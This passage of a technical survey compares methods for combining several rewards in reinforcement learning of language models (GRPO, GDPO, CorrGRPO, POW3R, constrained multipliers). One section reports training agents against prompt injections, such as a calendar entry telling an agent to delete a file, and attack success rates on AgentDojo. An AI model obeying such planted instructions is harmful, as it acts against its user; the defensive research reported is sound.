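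A trainer can also make an all-or-nothing reward less sparse by choosing suitable prompts and keeping rubrics short. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon did this while training a model with 106 billion parameters. The instruction-following stage came after reinforcement learning on reasoning and coding, and the policy earned a reward only if it met every criterion.

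The training data included 14,000 single requests, each with two to six constraints that programs could check. Another 13,000 prompts were conversations, with an average of 2.7 criteria for the final response. A policy that meets 75% of criteria would satisfy all of a typical conversation's criteria almost half the time. The team also removed prompts that the policy passed in at least seven of eight attempts, and prompts that a stronger model failed in all four attempts. These filters left fewer groups in which every rollout would earn the same reward.

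Training lasted 90 steps, with 16 rollouts per prompt:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 90.5 | 94.5 |
| IFBench | 63.8 | 77.8 |
| MultiChallenge | 31.1 | 55.8 |
| AdvancedIF | 45.5 | 62.9 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 67.9 | 71.1 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 87.6 | 86.4 |

Instruction following improved without noticeable harm to reasoning. The drop on AIME is smaller than the 4.6-point difference between two tests of an earlier version of the model on the same problems. The effect on open-ended writing is less clear, because the team didn't report writing scores from immediately before and after this stage. After three further stages of training on agent tasks, the model scored 38.6 on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, compared with 60.3 for the official release built from the same base model. A final stage with a reward model raised the score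 to 53.0.

Chang and colleagues didn't train a version with partial credit, so their results show that an all-or-nothing reward can work well at this scale, but not that it works better than the alternatives.

They also left out criteria for optional extras. When these were included, with about ten criteria per prompt, the policy tried to cover as many criteria as possible and wrote long, repetitive responses. With only necessary criteria, its final responses became shorter during training.

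Gunjal and colleagues found the opposite effect on scores. Rubrics with only essential criteria led to 34.9% on HealthBench, compared with 37.2% for full rubrics. Both results can hold, because the essential-only rubrics also dropped the important criteria, and responses score higher on HealthBench when they cover many medical points. The effect of an optional criterion also depends on the formula. In Gunjal and colleagues' weighted sum, it counts for less than a third as much as an essential one, whereas in an all-or-nothing reward, missing it lowers the reward as much as getting the answer wrong.

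## Normalizing several rewards during training

Verdicts of "met" or "not met" all have the same scale, so adding them is straightforward. But trainers often combine rewards with different scales, such as a format check scored 0 or 1 and a correctness score between −3 and 3. GRPO adds the rewards, then standardizes the total using the group's mean and standard deviation. Adding the rewards and dividing by the standard deviation both lose information, and several methods published in 2026 change one step or the other.

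### What the total hides

*GDPO*, a January 2026 paper from a team at NVIDIA, shows a problem with using GRPO to normalize the total of several rewards. It uses the smallest case, with two rollouts and two rewards that are each 0 or 1, so each rollout's total is 0, 1 or 2. GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 whether the totals are 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2. A rollout that beats the other on both rewards therefore gets the same advantage as one that beats it on only one.

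Dividing by the standard deviation causes this loss of information. With only two rollouts, GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 for any two unequal totals, even with a single reward. Without the division, totals of 0 and 2 give −1 and 1, while totals of 0 and 1 give −0.5 and 0.5.

Adding the rewards also makes the vague and long chart descriptions tie, and removing the division doesn't fix this. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on training models to caption images, proves that for any number of rewards, responses with equal weighted totals get equal advantages, however they earned those totals. The NVIDIA team also counted how many different sets of advantages each method can produce, and found that removing the division from GRPO added only a few.

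### GDPO's three steps

GDPO standardizes the rewards before adding them:

1. Within each group, standardize each reward separately. For reward k and rollout i, this gives A_k,i = (r_k,i − mean(r_k)) / std(r_k).
2. Add the results for each rollout, A_i = A_1,i + … + A_n,i, with a weight on each term if some rewards matter more.
3. Subtract the mean of these sums over the whole batch of prompts, and divide by their standard deviation over the batch.

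The last step stops the advantages from growing as trainers add rewards. Some of NVIDIA's runs failed to converge without it. The sums in each group already average zero, so the batch mean is also zero and the step only divides every advantage in the batch by the same number.

In the two-rollout case, a rollout that scores higher on both rewards now gets 1.41 before the last step, and one that scores higher on one reward and ties on the other gets 0.71. GDPO can also distinguish between rollouts with equal total rewards. Suppose that in a group of four chart descriptions, one names the largest value but is too long, two are short enough but omit the value, and one is too long and omits the value.

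| Rollout | Names the value | Under 80 words | Total | GRPO | GDPO before batch scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Third | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Fourth | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.50 | −1.37 |

GDPO gives a larger standardized reward to the rarer success. Only one rollout names the value, so its reward for doing so standardizes to 1.5. Two rollouts meet the length limit, so the reward each gets for that standardizes to 0.87.

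GDPO also penalizes a failure more when it is rarer. If a share p of the rollouts earns a yes-or-no reward, the gap between passing and failing scores after standardization is about 1/√(p(1 − p)). The gap is 2 when half the rollouts pass and 3.3 when 10% or 90% do. GDPO therefore gives the most weight to the rewards that split the group least evenly.

GDPO breaks the tie between the vague and long chart descriptions when they are grouped with the complete one and the single sentence. The vague one gets 0.13 and the long one −0.13 before batch scaling. Three of the four rollouts met the length limit but only two named the largest value, so GDPO penalizes breaking the limit slightly more than omitting the value. If two rollouts had broken the limit and only one had omitted the value, the order would reverse. The tie-break depends on how the other rollouts did, and the user may have the opposite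 preference.

### When the separate terms cancel

*GDPO* also describes a group of three rollouts where the first reward is (1, 1, 0) and the second is (0, 0, 1), so every rollout totals 1. GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero. With equal weights, GDPO does too, although the paper presents this as a case where GDPO keeps a signal. The first reward standardizes to (0.58, 0.58, −1.15) and the second to (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15), so their sum is zero for every rollout, and batch scaling leaves it at zero.

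The same cancellation happens whenever two yes-or-no rewards are exact opposites within a group. Unequal weights would prevent it, but they would also make GRPO's totals unequal and so give GRPO a signal too. Zero may be the right result for a trainer who values both rewards equally, since no rollout did better than another. But the policy can't learn from such a group how to earn both rewards at once.

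Strong results on some rewards can also outweigh a serious failure on another. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains caregiver agents, points out that GDPO can give a positive advantage to a rollout that violates safety. The paper uses ten rollouts per group and five rewards, one of them for safety. Suppose a single rollout violates safety, and each of the other four rewards goes to half the group. The violation lowers that rollout's advantage by 2.85, but receiving all four other rewards raises it by 3.79, so training makes the unsafe behavior more likely. GRPO would also give this rollout a positive advantage.

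### Tool calling

In its first experiment, NVIDIA trained models to call software tools. Each of the 4,000 training examples had a question and the correct calls. The format reward was 0 or 1, depending on the structure of the response. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, depending on how well the tool names, parameter names and parameter values matched the correct ones. Training lasted 100 steps, with four rollouts per question. The team then tested the models on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard and averaged the results of five runs.

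| Model | Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| | GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | None | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GDPO did better than GRPO on every measure, though its lead on format shrank from 4.3 points for the smaller model to 0.6 for the larger one.

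Without division by the standard deviation, the model never learned the format under GRPO, even though the correctness reward rose about as high in training as it did with GDPO. The team attributes this to instability. The reward ranges suggest a more specific reason. Two rollouts can differ by up to 6 points on correctness but by only 1 on format. When rollouts tie on correctness and differ on format, the division scales that 1-point gap up to the usual size. Without it, the resulting update stays small compared with those from prompts where correctness varies.

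The unequal ranges may also explain part of GDPO's lead, because standardizing each reward separately gives the format reward more influence. Rescaling the correctness reward before using GRPO could have a similar effect, but the comparison kept the original ranges. NVIDIA then tested GDPO with length limits, different weights and conditioned rewards. On instruction following, GRPO and GDPO have performed nearly equally.

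More influence for minor rewards can mean less for the main one. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning runs, logs four attempts at GDPO or variants of it:

- Plain GDPO with five rewards failed.
- A version with rewards for strategies was unstable.
- A version that restricted when those rewards applied ran out of memory around step 213, without having learned anything.
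- A version that budgeted the rewards had also learned nothing by about step 250.

None of the GDPO runs beat a baseline that made the other rewards depend on correctness. According to the logs, standardizing each reward separately diluted the correctness signal. The runs come from one project, and a memory error cut one short, so they are weak evidence against GDPO in general. But the explanation is plausible, because if four minor rewards each get the same spread as correctness, the policy can gain more from them together than from a correct answer.

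### Rewards that rise and fall together

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, kept GRPO's total but changed the number that divides it. They started from a standard identity. The variance of a total is the sum of every covariance between its parts, including each part's covariance with itself, which is its variance. For two rewards,

Var(R₁ + R₂) = Var(R₁) + Var(R₂) + 2 Cov(R₁, R₂)

If two rewards tend to rise together, their covariance is positive and their total varies more. GRPO then divides by a larger standard deviation, so a total that is a given amount above the group's mean produces a smaller advantage. If the rewards trade off, the covariance is negative and the same difference produces a larger advantage. Hu and colleagues consider this adjustment useful because rewards that rise together partly repeat the same information.

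However, covariance also depends on scale. In their example, four rollouts each have three rewards. The first two are almost duplicates, with a correlation of 0.98, and the third has a correlation of 0.11 with each of them. But the third has a much larger range. Its variance of 14.17 makes up 91% of the total variance of 15.55, so the overlap between the first two hardly affects the divisor.

CorrGRPO replaces each covariance with the corresponding correlation, which doesn't depend on scale:

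A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / √(sum of all correlations ρ_lm)

Here R_i is rollout i's total reward, and ρ_lm is the correlation between rewards l and m within the group. Each reward's correlation with itself is 1. In the example, the correlations add up to 5.39, so CorrGRPO divides by √5.39 ≈ 2.32, while GRPO divides by 3.94. Every advantage in the group is therefore 1.7 times as large as under GRPO.

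All the rollouts in a group share the same divisor, so CorrGRPO changes how strongly each prompt affects the policy compared with other prompts, but not the order of the rollouts within a group or the ratios between their advantages. The vague and long chart descriptions would still tie at zero, so the method doesn't recover the differences between rollouts that adding the rewards hides.

It can also produce extreme advantages. Suppose the rewards are again (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), but the second has a weight of 0.5. Their correlation is −1, so the four correlations add up to zero. The team's code adds a millionth under the square root to avoid dividing by zero, which makes the divisor 0.001 and the advantages 167, 167 and −333. A trainer who expects rewards to conflict would need another limit on the updates.

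### CorrGRPO on code and agents

Hu and colleagues trained four sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on 2,641 LeetCode programming problems, with eight rollouts per problem. Seven rewards covered format, valid syntax, compiling, running without errors, passing every test, similarity to a reference solution, and speed. Passing every test had the largest weight, 0.6. These are the average shares of problems solved across four coding tests:

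| Model size | Before training | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 23.8% | 26.0% | 26.0% | 28.1% |
| 1.5B | 32.5% | 35.6% | 35.4% | 36.4% |
| 3B | 41.9% | 43.3% | 43.4% | 45.6% |
| 7B | 47.6% | 47.3% | 48.9% | 51.5% |

CorrGRPO did best at every model size, while GDPO was within 0.2 points of GRPO at every size but the largest. On the 228 held-out LeetCode problems, the largest model solved 24.1% after CorrGRPO, 16.2% after GDPO and 15.8% after GRPO. CorrGRPO improved this model's solve rate over training but left the share of its programs that ran without errors at 80.7%, compared with 84.2% after GDPO.

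The correlations may not be the main reason for these gains, because CorrGRPO also omits GRPO's division by how much the rewards vary. With a single reward, the correlations add up to 1, and this omission is the only difference from GRPO. In one run with two rewards, the share of programs that ran without errors stayed between 0.92 and 0.96 while the share that passed every test rose from 0.36 to 0.54. If a typical group matched these averages, the correlation would have risen from about 0.19 to 0.27 and the divisor from 1.54 to 1.60, which would shrink the advantages by only 3%. The coding comparison doesn't include a run of GRPO without the division, which would show how much the correlations add.

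Other changes to GRPO helped nearly as much. DAPO, a variant that clips differently and filters out uninformative groups, averaged 50.7% with the largest model. Adding CorrGRPO raised DAPO's average to 50.9% but lowered GDPO's from 48.9% to 48.2%.

The team also trained agents to complete tasks while resisting prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in the data a tool returns. In one task, the user asks for the email addresses of the people invited to an event, and the event's calendar entry contains an instruction to delete a file. The agent earns one reward for completing the user's task and another if the attack fails. These rewards can conflict, since an agent that never opens the calendar avoids the attack but can't complete the task.

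On 390 attacked tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark, the results were:

| Model | Tasks completed, GRPO | Tasks completed, CorrGRPO | Attacks that succeeded, GRPO | Attacks that succeeded, CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 66.9% | 84.4% | 0% | 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.0% | 83.1% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.2% | 75.1% | 2.1% | 1.5% |

The smallest model completed 68 more tasks with CorrGRPO than with GRPO, but six attacks succeeded against it, compared with none against the GRPO model. Someone whose agent can delete files or send money might reasonably prefer the GRPO model. On InjecAgent, a separate test of prompt injections, CorrGRPO was safer for all three models, and it cut the smallest model's rate of successful attacks from 8.8% to 5.5%. Hu and colleagues didn't train these agents with GDPO, so the comparison between CorrGRPO and GDPO covers only code.

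### When rewards barely vary

Dividing by the standard deviation can also turn tiny differences into large advantages. If those differences are noise, the policy learns from noise. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, derive a lower limit on the resulting error. When GRPO estimates an update from K rollouts for one prompt, the expected squared error is at least

(1/K) × (σ²/V) × S

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the reward, V is the variance of the reward itself, and S is the mean squared size of the gradient of a rollout's log-probability. If the noise stays the same while V falls to a hundredth of its previous value, the limit becomes 100 times higher. If the reward has no noise, the limit is zero, so the problem affects judges and reward models more than programs that count words.

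Using several rewards can make this worse when they trade off against each other. Suppose a judge scores four responses 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for detail, and 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.91 for brevity. The totals are 1, 1, 1 and 1.01. GRPO gives the last response an advantage of 1.5 and the others −0.5 because of a 0.01 difference that may be noise in the judge's scoring. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) cites this effect as a reason to use GDPO. GDPO avoids it here, since the sums of its normalized rewards are all within 0.013 of zero before batch scaling.

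But GDPO amplifies noise when one of the rewards barely varies. Suppose a judge scores the tone of four responses 0.80, 0.81, 0.80 and 0.80, and only the first and third responses are correct.

| Response | Correct | Tone | GRPO | GDPO before batch scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.37 |
| Second | 0 | 0.81 | −0.86 | 0.63 |
| Third | 1 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.37 |
| Fourth | 0 | 0.80 | −0.87 | −1.37 |

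Under GRPO, the tone scores have almost no effect on the advantages. GDPO magnifies the 0.01 difference until it outweighs correctness, so an incorrect response gets the highest advantage in the group. Many implementations add a small constant to the divisor, which prevents division by zero but does not stop GDPO from magnifying a difference of this size. Rounding the judge's scores before training would help, as would reducing the weight of a reward that rarely varies.

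Wang and colleagues also tested whether prompts with little variation in reward are worth training on. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, using only a quarter of the prompts at each step. The model solved 21.1% of puzzles when they used the quarter with the most varied rewards and 19.5% with the next quarter. It solved only 10.7% and 11.0% with the two quarters whose rewards varied least.

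They therefore propose a filter that, at each step, ranks the prompts by the variance of their rewards and keeps the top ones until they account for, say, 90% of the batch's total variance. With GRPO, the filter raised the success rate on Sokoban from 12.1% to 21.1%, but lowered it from 70.9% to 67.9% on FrozenLake, a navigation task. Filtering also hurt in another FrozenLake setup, where the variances differed little between prompts and so did not clearly separate useful prompts from useless ones.

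The division explains only part of the filter's benefit. With Dr. GRPO, a variant that leaves out the division, the filter changed results on four tasks by at most 1.4 points. But it raised PPO's score on Sokoban by 16 points, even though PPO doesn't standardize within groups either. Low-variance prompts also did harm because the KL penalty and a term that encourages variety had about the same combined effect on the policy for every prompt, so they dominated the update when the rewards provided little signal.

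Filtering prompts by total reward could remove useful ones. If some responses to a prompt are detailed and others brief, their totals may be nearly equal even though each reward varies widely. Filtering on each reward separately would keep such prompts.

### A fixed standard for constraints

*MDP-GRPO* addresses similar problems for prompts with one to six constraints and a fractional reward. If one of eight rollouts meets five of six constraints and the others meet four, GRPO gives that rollout an advantage of 2.47, the same as if it had met all six and the others none. If all eight rollouts tie, they provide no training signal, whether they meet none of the constraints or all six.

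MDP-GRPO therefore compares each rollout with a fixed standard as well as with its group. For a prompt with C constraints and a reward r, the fixed comparison is

δ = 2√C × (r − 0.5)

The fixed comparison measures how many standard deviations the rollout's result is from the average it would get if each constraint had a 50% chance of being met. The method then limits both comparisons by replacing a positive value v with 1.25 × tanh(0.8v) and a negative one with 2 × tanh(0.8v). This keeps every value between −2 and 1.25, so failures can count for more than successes. The final advantage is 80% the group comparison and 20% the fixed one.

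If every rollout in a group meets three of four constraints, each now gets an advantage of 0.17. If every rollout meets only one, each gets −0.27. The policy can therefore learn from groups whose advantages would all be zero under GRPO. This isn't always helpful, because rollouts that meet three constraints may all miss the same one, and the positive advantage still reinforces them.

The method also samples each group at several temperatures, which control how random the policy's word choices are. The higher temperatures make it more likely that the rollouts will differ. The team trained two small models on 3,000 prompts and compared the full method with GRPO and with a version that sampled at a single temperature. These are per-prompt accuracies on IFEval and on the team's own test of 500 prompts:

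| Model | Rollouts per prompt | Test | GRPO | Single temperature | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 8 | IFEval | 62.4 | 64.3 | 64.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8 | Own test | 29.0 | 33.4 | 32.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4 | IFEval | 58.2 | 58.9 | 59.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4 | Own test | 28.6 | 29.4 | 30.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8 | IFEval | 58.5 | 60.4 | 59.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8 | Own test | 24.8 | 25.4 | 25.2 |
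| Llama-3.2-3B | 4 | IFEval | 55.0 | 56.9 | 57.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4 | Own test | 21.6 | 22.6 | 22.8 |

The full method beat GRPO by 0.2 to 4.2 points in all eight comparisons and in four more on FollowBench. Many of these gains are small enough to be due to chance, but their consistency suggests a real, modest benefit. Across the three tests and both models, varying the temperature raised all six scores with groups of four rollouts per prompt but lowered all six with groups of eight. Trainers who can use larger groups can probably leave this variation out.

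## Setting priorities among rewards

Trainers usually care more about some rewards than others. They commonly express this by multiplying each reward by a weight before adding them together. The weights set how much of one reward makes up for a loss in another, but they don't set the order in which training improves them. For example, giving correctness a larger weight than brevity doesn't ensure that the model learns to answer correctly before it learns to shorten its answers.

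### Why a smaller weight may change little

In *GDPO*'s mathematics experiments, NVIDIA's team trained three models on 40,000 competition-level problems. A response earned a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and another 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. These rewards conflict on hard problems, which often need long reasoning. Before training, DeepSeek-R1-7B exceeded the limit in 86% of its responses on AIME, a difficult competition, but only 26% on the easier MATH test.

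The smallest model, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, earned almost the maximum length reward within about 100 steps under both GRPO and GDPO, while its correctness fell. Correctness then recovered and kept rising under GDPO, but under GRPO it began to decline again after about 400 steps.

The team then tried to favor correctness by reducing the weight of the length reward for the 7B model. Lowering it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME responses by at most 1.3 percentage points, and not always upwards. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly increased that share.

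A simple calculation, which ignores normalization, shows how this can happen. Suppose the policy solves a hard problem 40% of the time with long reasoning and 10% of the time with short reasoning. With a length weight of 1, the average reward is 1.1 for short reasoning and 0.4 for long reasoning. Lowering the weight to 0.5 still favors short reasoning, 0.6 to 0.4. Long reasoning earns more only when the weight is below 0.3, the difference between the two success rates.

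### Paying for length only when the answer is correct

A conditioned reward pays for one aspect only if another has reached a set level. NVIDIA's version pays for length only when the answer is correct:

conditioned length reward = 1, if the response is within 4,000 tokens and correct; otherwise 0

In the example above, short reasoning now gets an average reward of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, so long reasoning gets a higher reward even with a length weight of 1. On a problem that the policy never solves, the plain reward still encourages it to give up quickly, while the conditioned reward is zero.

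These are the results for DeepSeek-R1-7B, with averages over five mathematics tests:

| Training | AIME accuracy | AIME overlong | Average accuracy | Average overlong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% | 68.0% | 54.2% |
| GRPO, plain length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% | 68.3% | 0.9% |
| GDPO, plain length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% | 68.9% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, conditioned | 53.3% | 29.2% | 68.3% | 10.7% |
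| GDPO, conditioned | 57.7% | 12.3% | 70.3% | 4.9% |

With GDPO, conditioning raised AIME accuracy by 4.6 points, and the share of overlong responses rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. AIME has only 30 problems, so the gain is about 1.4 problems. Accuracy also rose on two other tests, stayed the same on MATH and fell by 0.4 points on the fifth. With GRPO, conditioning raised accuracy on AIME but lowered it on three of the other four tests.

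Conditioning also made the weight more useful. As the team lowered the weight on the conditioned reward from 1 to 0.25, the share of overlong responses rose steadily.

Conditioning still doesn't give correctness strict priority. If the policy solves a problem 80% of the time with long reasoning and 50% with short reasoning, the expected conditioned reward is 0.8 for long reasoning and 1.0 for short, so training would favor the less accurate behavior. A trainer who can't accept that loss of accuracy also needs a smaller weight on the brevity reward or a limit on how far accuracy can fall.

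### Weights that change during training

A policy may master one reward long before another. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from the tool-calling task that NVIDIA used. The correctness reward leveled off after 25 to 30 steps, and the format reward rose quickly only after that. A trainer who assumed that format was easier to learn would have expected the opposite order.

Once a policy reliably earns a reward, the remaining differences in that reward between rollouts may be mostly noise. SAW (Stage-Aware Dynamic Weighting) therefore weights each reward by its coefficient of variation across the batch (the standard deviation divided by the mean). If 95% of responses meet the length limit and 50% are correct, the coefficients are 0.23 for length and 1 for correctness, so length gets 19% of the weight and correctness gets 81%.

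Adding SAW to GDPO raised tool-calling accuracy slightly, from 33.8% to 34.0% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 35.6% to 36.6% for a 3-billion-parameter model. SAW added less than 3% to the time per step, while a method that compared the gradients of each reward more than doubled it. He, Bi and colleagues tested SAW with only two rewards at a time.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, look at how far each reward is from its maximum. Their method, SA-MRPO, multiplies a reward's weight in GDPO by

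(1 − s)^γ

where s is the batch's average reward on a scale from 0 (the minimum) to 1 (the maximum), and γ controls how strongly the weight shrinks. If the length reward averages 0.95 and correctness 0.4, the factors at γ = 1 are 0.05 and 0.6, so correctness counts 12 times as much. At γ = 0, the method is the same as GDPO.

The change can reverse whether training encourages a response. Suppose two of ten rollouts for a hard problem are short enough and five are correct. A short but wrong rollout has a standardized length reward of 2 and a standardized correctness reward of −1. GDPO adds them to get 1, so it reinforces the wrong answer. With the averages above and γ = 0.75, the sum becomes −0.47. The sign changes at

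γ* = ln(2/1) / ln(0.6/0.05) ≈ 0.28

where 2/1 is the ratio of the two standardized rewards, ignoring their signs, and 0.6/0.05 is the ratio of the distances from the maximum.

However, the method does not prevent a reward that the policy has already learned from falling again. In 15 comparisons on mathematics tests, SA-MRPO was more accurate than GDPO in 12 but produced more overlong responses in 10, although never more than 1.7%. Reducing the weight of a high reward can also reverse the trainer's priorities. If safety starts with four times the weight of helpfulness, and their average rewards are 0.95 and 0.5, then at γ = 1 helpfulness ends up with 2.5 times the weight of safety.

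In another experiment, Wang, Chen and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with a length reward that starts to fall at 1,024 tokens and reaches zero at 2,048. These are the average rewards after training:

| Method | Correctness | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.327 | 0.419 |
| GDPO | 0.448 | 0.997 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.25 | 0.476 | 0.986 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.5 | 0.485 | 0.966 |
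| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.75 | 0.533 | 0.923 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 1 | 0.540 | 0.899 |
| SAW | 0.510 | 0.927 |

The GDPO and SA-MRPO results form a trade-off curve in which higher correctness comes with a lower length reward. Choosing γ selects a point on that curve, so the trainer still has to decide how much each reward matters.

None of these methods removed the conflict. On AIME, accuracy fell from 50.0% before training to 22.2% with GDPO, 25.6% with SAW and 28.3% with SA-MRPO at γ = 0.75. SA-MRPO did better on three easier tests, which raised its average over all four from 47.8% to 49.9%. SAW averaged 47.4%, but with only two or three runs per method, the gap between SAW and SA-MRPO could be due to chance.

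Noise can also make these rules set the wrong weights. If a faulty verifier sets some length rewards to zero, the average falls and length seems to have more room for improvement than it does. Wang, Chen and colleagues tested this by zeroing 30% of the length rewards. Correctness fell by 5.9 points with GDPO, by 2.1 to 2.7 points with SAW and SA-MRPO, and by 10.2 points with DVAO, which adjusts weights according to how much each reward varies. The drop erased nearly all of DVAO's gain from training. Each result comes from a single run, so the ranking is uncertain, but changing the weights doesn't reliably protect a policy from a faulty verifier.

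### Criteria that the policy can learn now

Rubrics raise the same problem on a smaller scale, since each prompt has its own list of weighted criteria. In *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, a paper from the data company Scale AI, Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how often criteria distinguish between rollouts. They sampled responses from two untrained policies to 1,300 prompts, some with images and some about health. Depending on the policy and dataset, 17% to 26% of the criteria were passed by every rollout and 20% to 33% were passed by none. Together, these criteria held 45% to 51% of the weight. The weights people had assigned to criteria were almost unrelated to how much the verdicts varied between rollouts.

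Tyagi and colleagues describe this as applying training pressure to criteria the policy can't learn from. But such criteria don't affect GRPO's advantages, so the balance among the criteria that do vary is more important.

Their method, POW3R, changes that balance. It multiplies each criterion's weight by a factor based on the standard deviation of its verdicts, compared with the average for its category, such as truthfulness or style. The factors stay between 0.67 and 1.5 and change gradually. Suppose a category has three equally weighted criteria. All rollouts pass the first, half pass the second and one eighth pass the third. If those rates persisted, the criteria's shares of the category's weight would move from a third each to about 21%, 44% and 35%. The first criterion keeps some weight in case the policy starts to fail it.

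The human weights still determine the score in evaluation, so the trainer's target stays the same. These are the results on 1,000 held-out prompts with images, averaged over three runs:

| Reward | Qwen3-VL-4B, weighted score | Qwen3-VL-4B, all required criteria met | Qwen3-VL-8B, weighted score | Qwen3-VL-8B, all required criteria met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.6% | 14.7% | 46.8% | 18.4% |
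| All-or-nothing | 42.8% | 14.6% | 47.0% | 18.3% |
| Fixed weights | 47.1% | 17.9% | 49.5% | 20.7% |
| Fixed weights, equal categories | 47.9% | 18.7% | 50.4% | 21.6% |
| POW3R | 48.8% | 20.2% | 51.6% | 22.6% |

Giving each category an equal share accounts for a good part of the improvement over fixed weights. The changing factors add about another point. In a separate comparison by Yazdani and colleagues, POW3R beat ordinary GRPO by 0.9 points. Their own method, which predicts each criterion's difficulty from its wording, beat GRPO by 1.7 points.

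A trainer can also make a criterion informative again when every rollout passes it. *RuACT* (2026) has a model propose finer criteria and keeps up to three that some rollouts pass and others fail. These share the original's weight. For example, if every chart description names the largest value, a finer criterion could be whether the description also gives the year.

### Thresholds in place of weights

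Constrained optimization maximizes one reward while keeping another quantity within a limit. For example, a trainer could ask for the shortest answers possible as long as no more than 10% are wrong. A trainer may find it easier to name an acceptable error rate than to decide how much correctness to give up for brevity.

The usual method turns the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight, called a multiplier:

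objective = R − λ(C − d)

where R is the average reward, C is the rate of violations, d is the permitted rate and λ is the multiplier. After each policy update, the multiplier changes too:

new λ = max(0, λ + η(C − d))

where η sets the size of the change. If 25% of answers are wrong and η is 2, λ rises by 0.3. If the error rate then falls to 8%, λ falls by 0.04. Training thus increases the penalty until the policy meets the limit, then relaxes it.

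Dai and colleagues used this approach in Safe RLHF in 2023 to make a language model more helpful while limiting harm. In the same year, Moskovitz and colleagues used it to stop a policy from pushing one part of a combined reward too far. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) adapts it to preference pairs, using Safe RLHF's models to score help and harm. The multiplier rose while the policy exceeded the harm limit, then fell. Loosening the limit made responses more helpful but less harmless.

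Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, introduced multipliers into GRPO. They found that if the trainer adds the rewards and penalties before normalizing, the shared standard deviation changes with every multiplier, so raising one also changes the influence of the others. They therefore normalize each component first, as GDPO does, and then apply the multipliers.

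They tested the method on GSM8K's school mathematics problems. The method rewarded short answers while setting minimum levels for correctness, valid format and giving the answer as an integer.

| Qwen2.5 model | GDPO, correct | GDPO, tokens | With floors, correct | With floors, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 62.9% | 297 | 71.2% | 293 |
| 3B | 77.0% | 330 | 80.2% | 350 |
| 7B | 76.8% | 127 | 88.7% | 257 |

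The difference is clearest in the largest model. With GDPO, its answers were half as long as those of the version with floors, but its correctness was 12 points lower. PPO with multipliers did about as well as the new method on this model, at 89.1%, though with longer answers. The floors therefore seem to matter more than the choice between PPO and GRPO. Girgis and colleagues didn't report a separate run with a conditioned length reward, which might have prevented some of GDPO's drop in correctness.

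A similar approach was tested on driving. The benchmark's score combines progress and comfort but falls to zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road, drives in the wrong direction or ignores a traffic light. Training directly on this score lowered it from 0.651 to 0.612 on real scenes. The car made more progress but also caused more collisions, so making the reward depend on safety wasn't enough to give safety priority. The score rose to 0.774 when training used 99% targets for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and driving in the right direction, with a multiplier for each target. The policy still missed the second target, staying on the road in only 93% of scenes.

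*CAPO* (2026), which improves agents' system prompts, also supports adjustable penalties. It reports that adjusted multipliers kept constraints satisfied across domains, while fixed weights and fixed penalties did not.

Multipliers don't remove every conflict between rewards. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) compared nine methods, including multipliers, for combining rewards for accuracy, brevity and clarity. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, eight of them made responses shorter and clearer while accuracy fell from its peak, and the ninth failed to learn. With Qwen3-1.7B, only the plain weighted sum lost accuracy in this way, so the starting model mattered at least as much as the method.

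Lu and Jiang explain part of this with covariance. After a small update, the average of one reward rises if responses with a higher total reward also tend to score higher on that one. When they trained on IFEval's instructions with a weighted sum of rewards, constraint following rose by 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, while helpfulness fell by 0.04. Helpfulness had a negative covariance with the total on 42% of the prompts, so raising the total on those prompts tended to make responses less helpful. But the rule describes only one small step, and it did little to predict what happened in a summarization test, where summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about four and left out most of the content.

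### Compromises that a weighted sum can't reach

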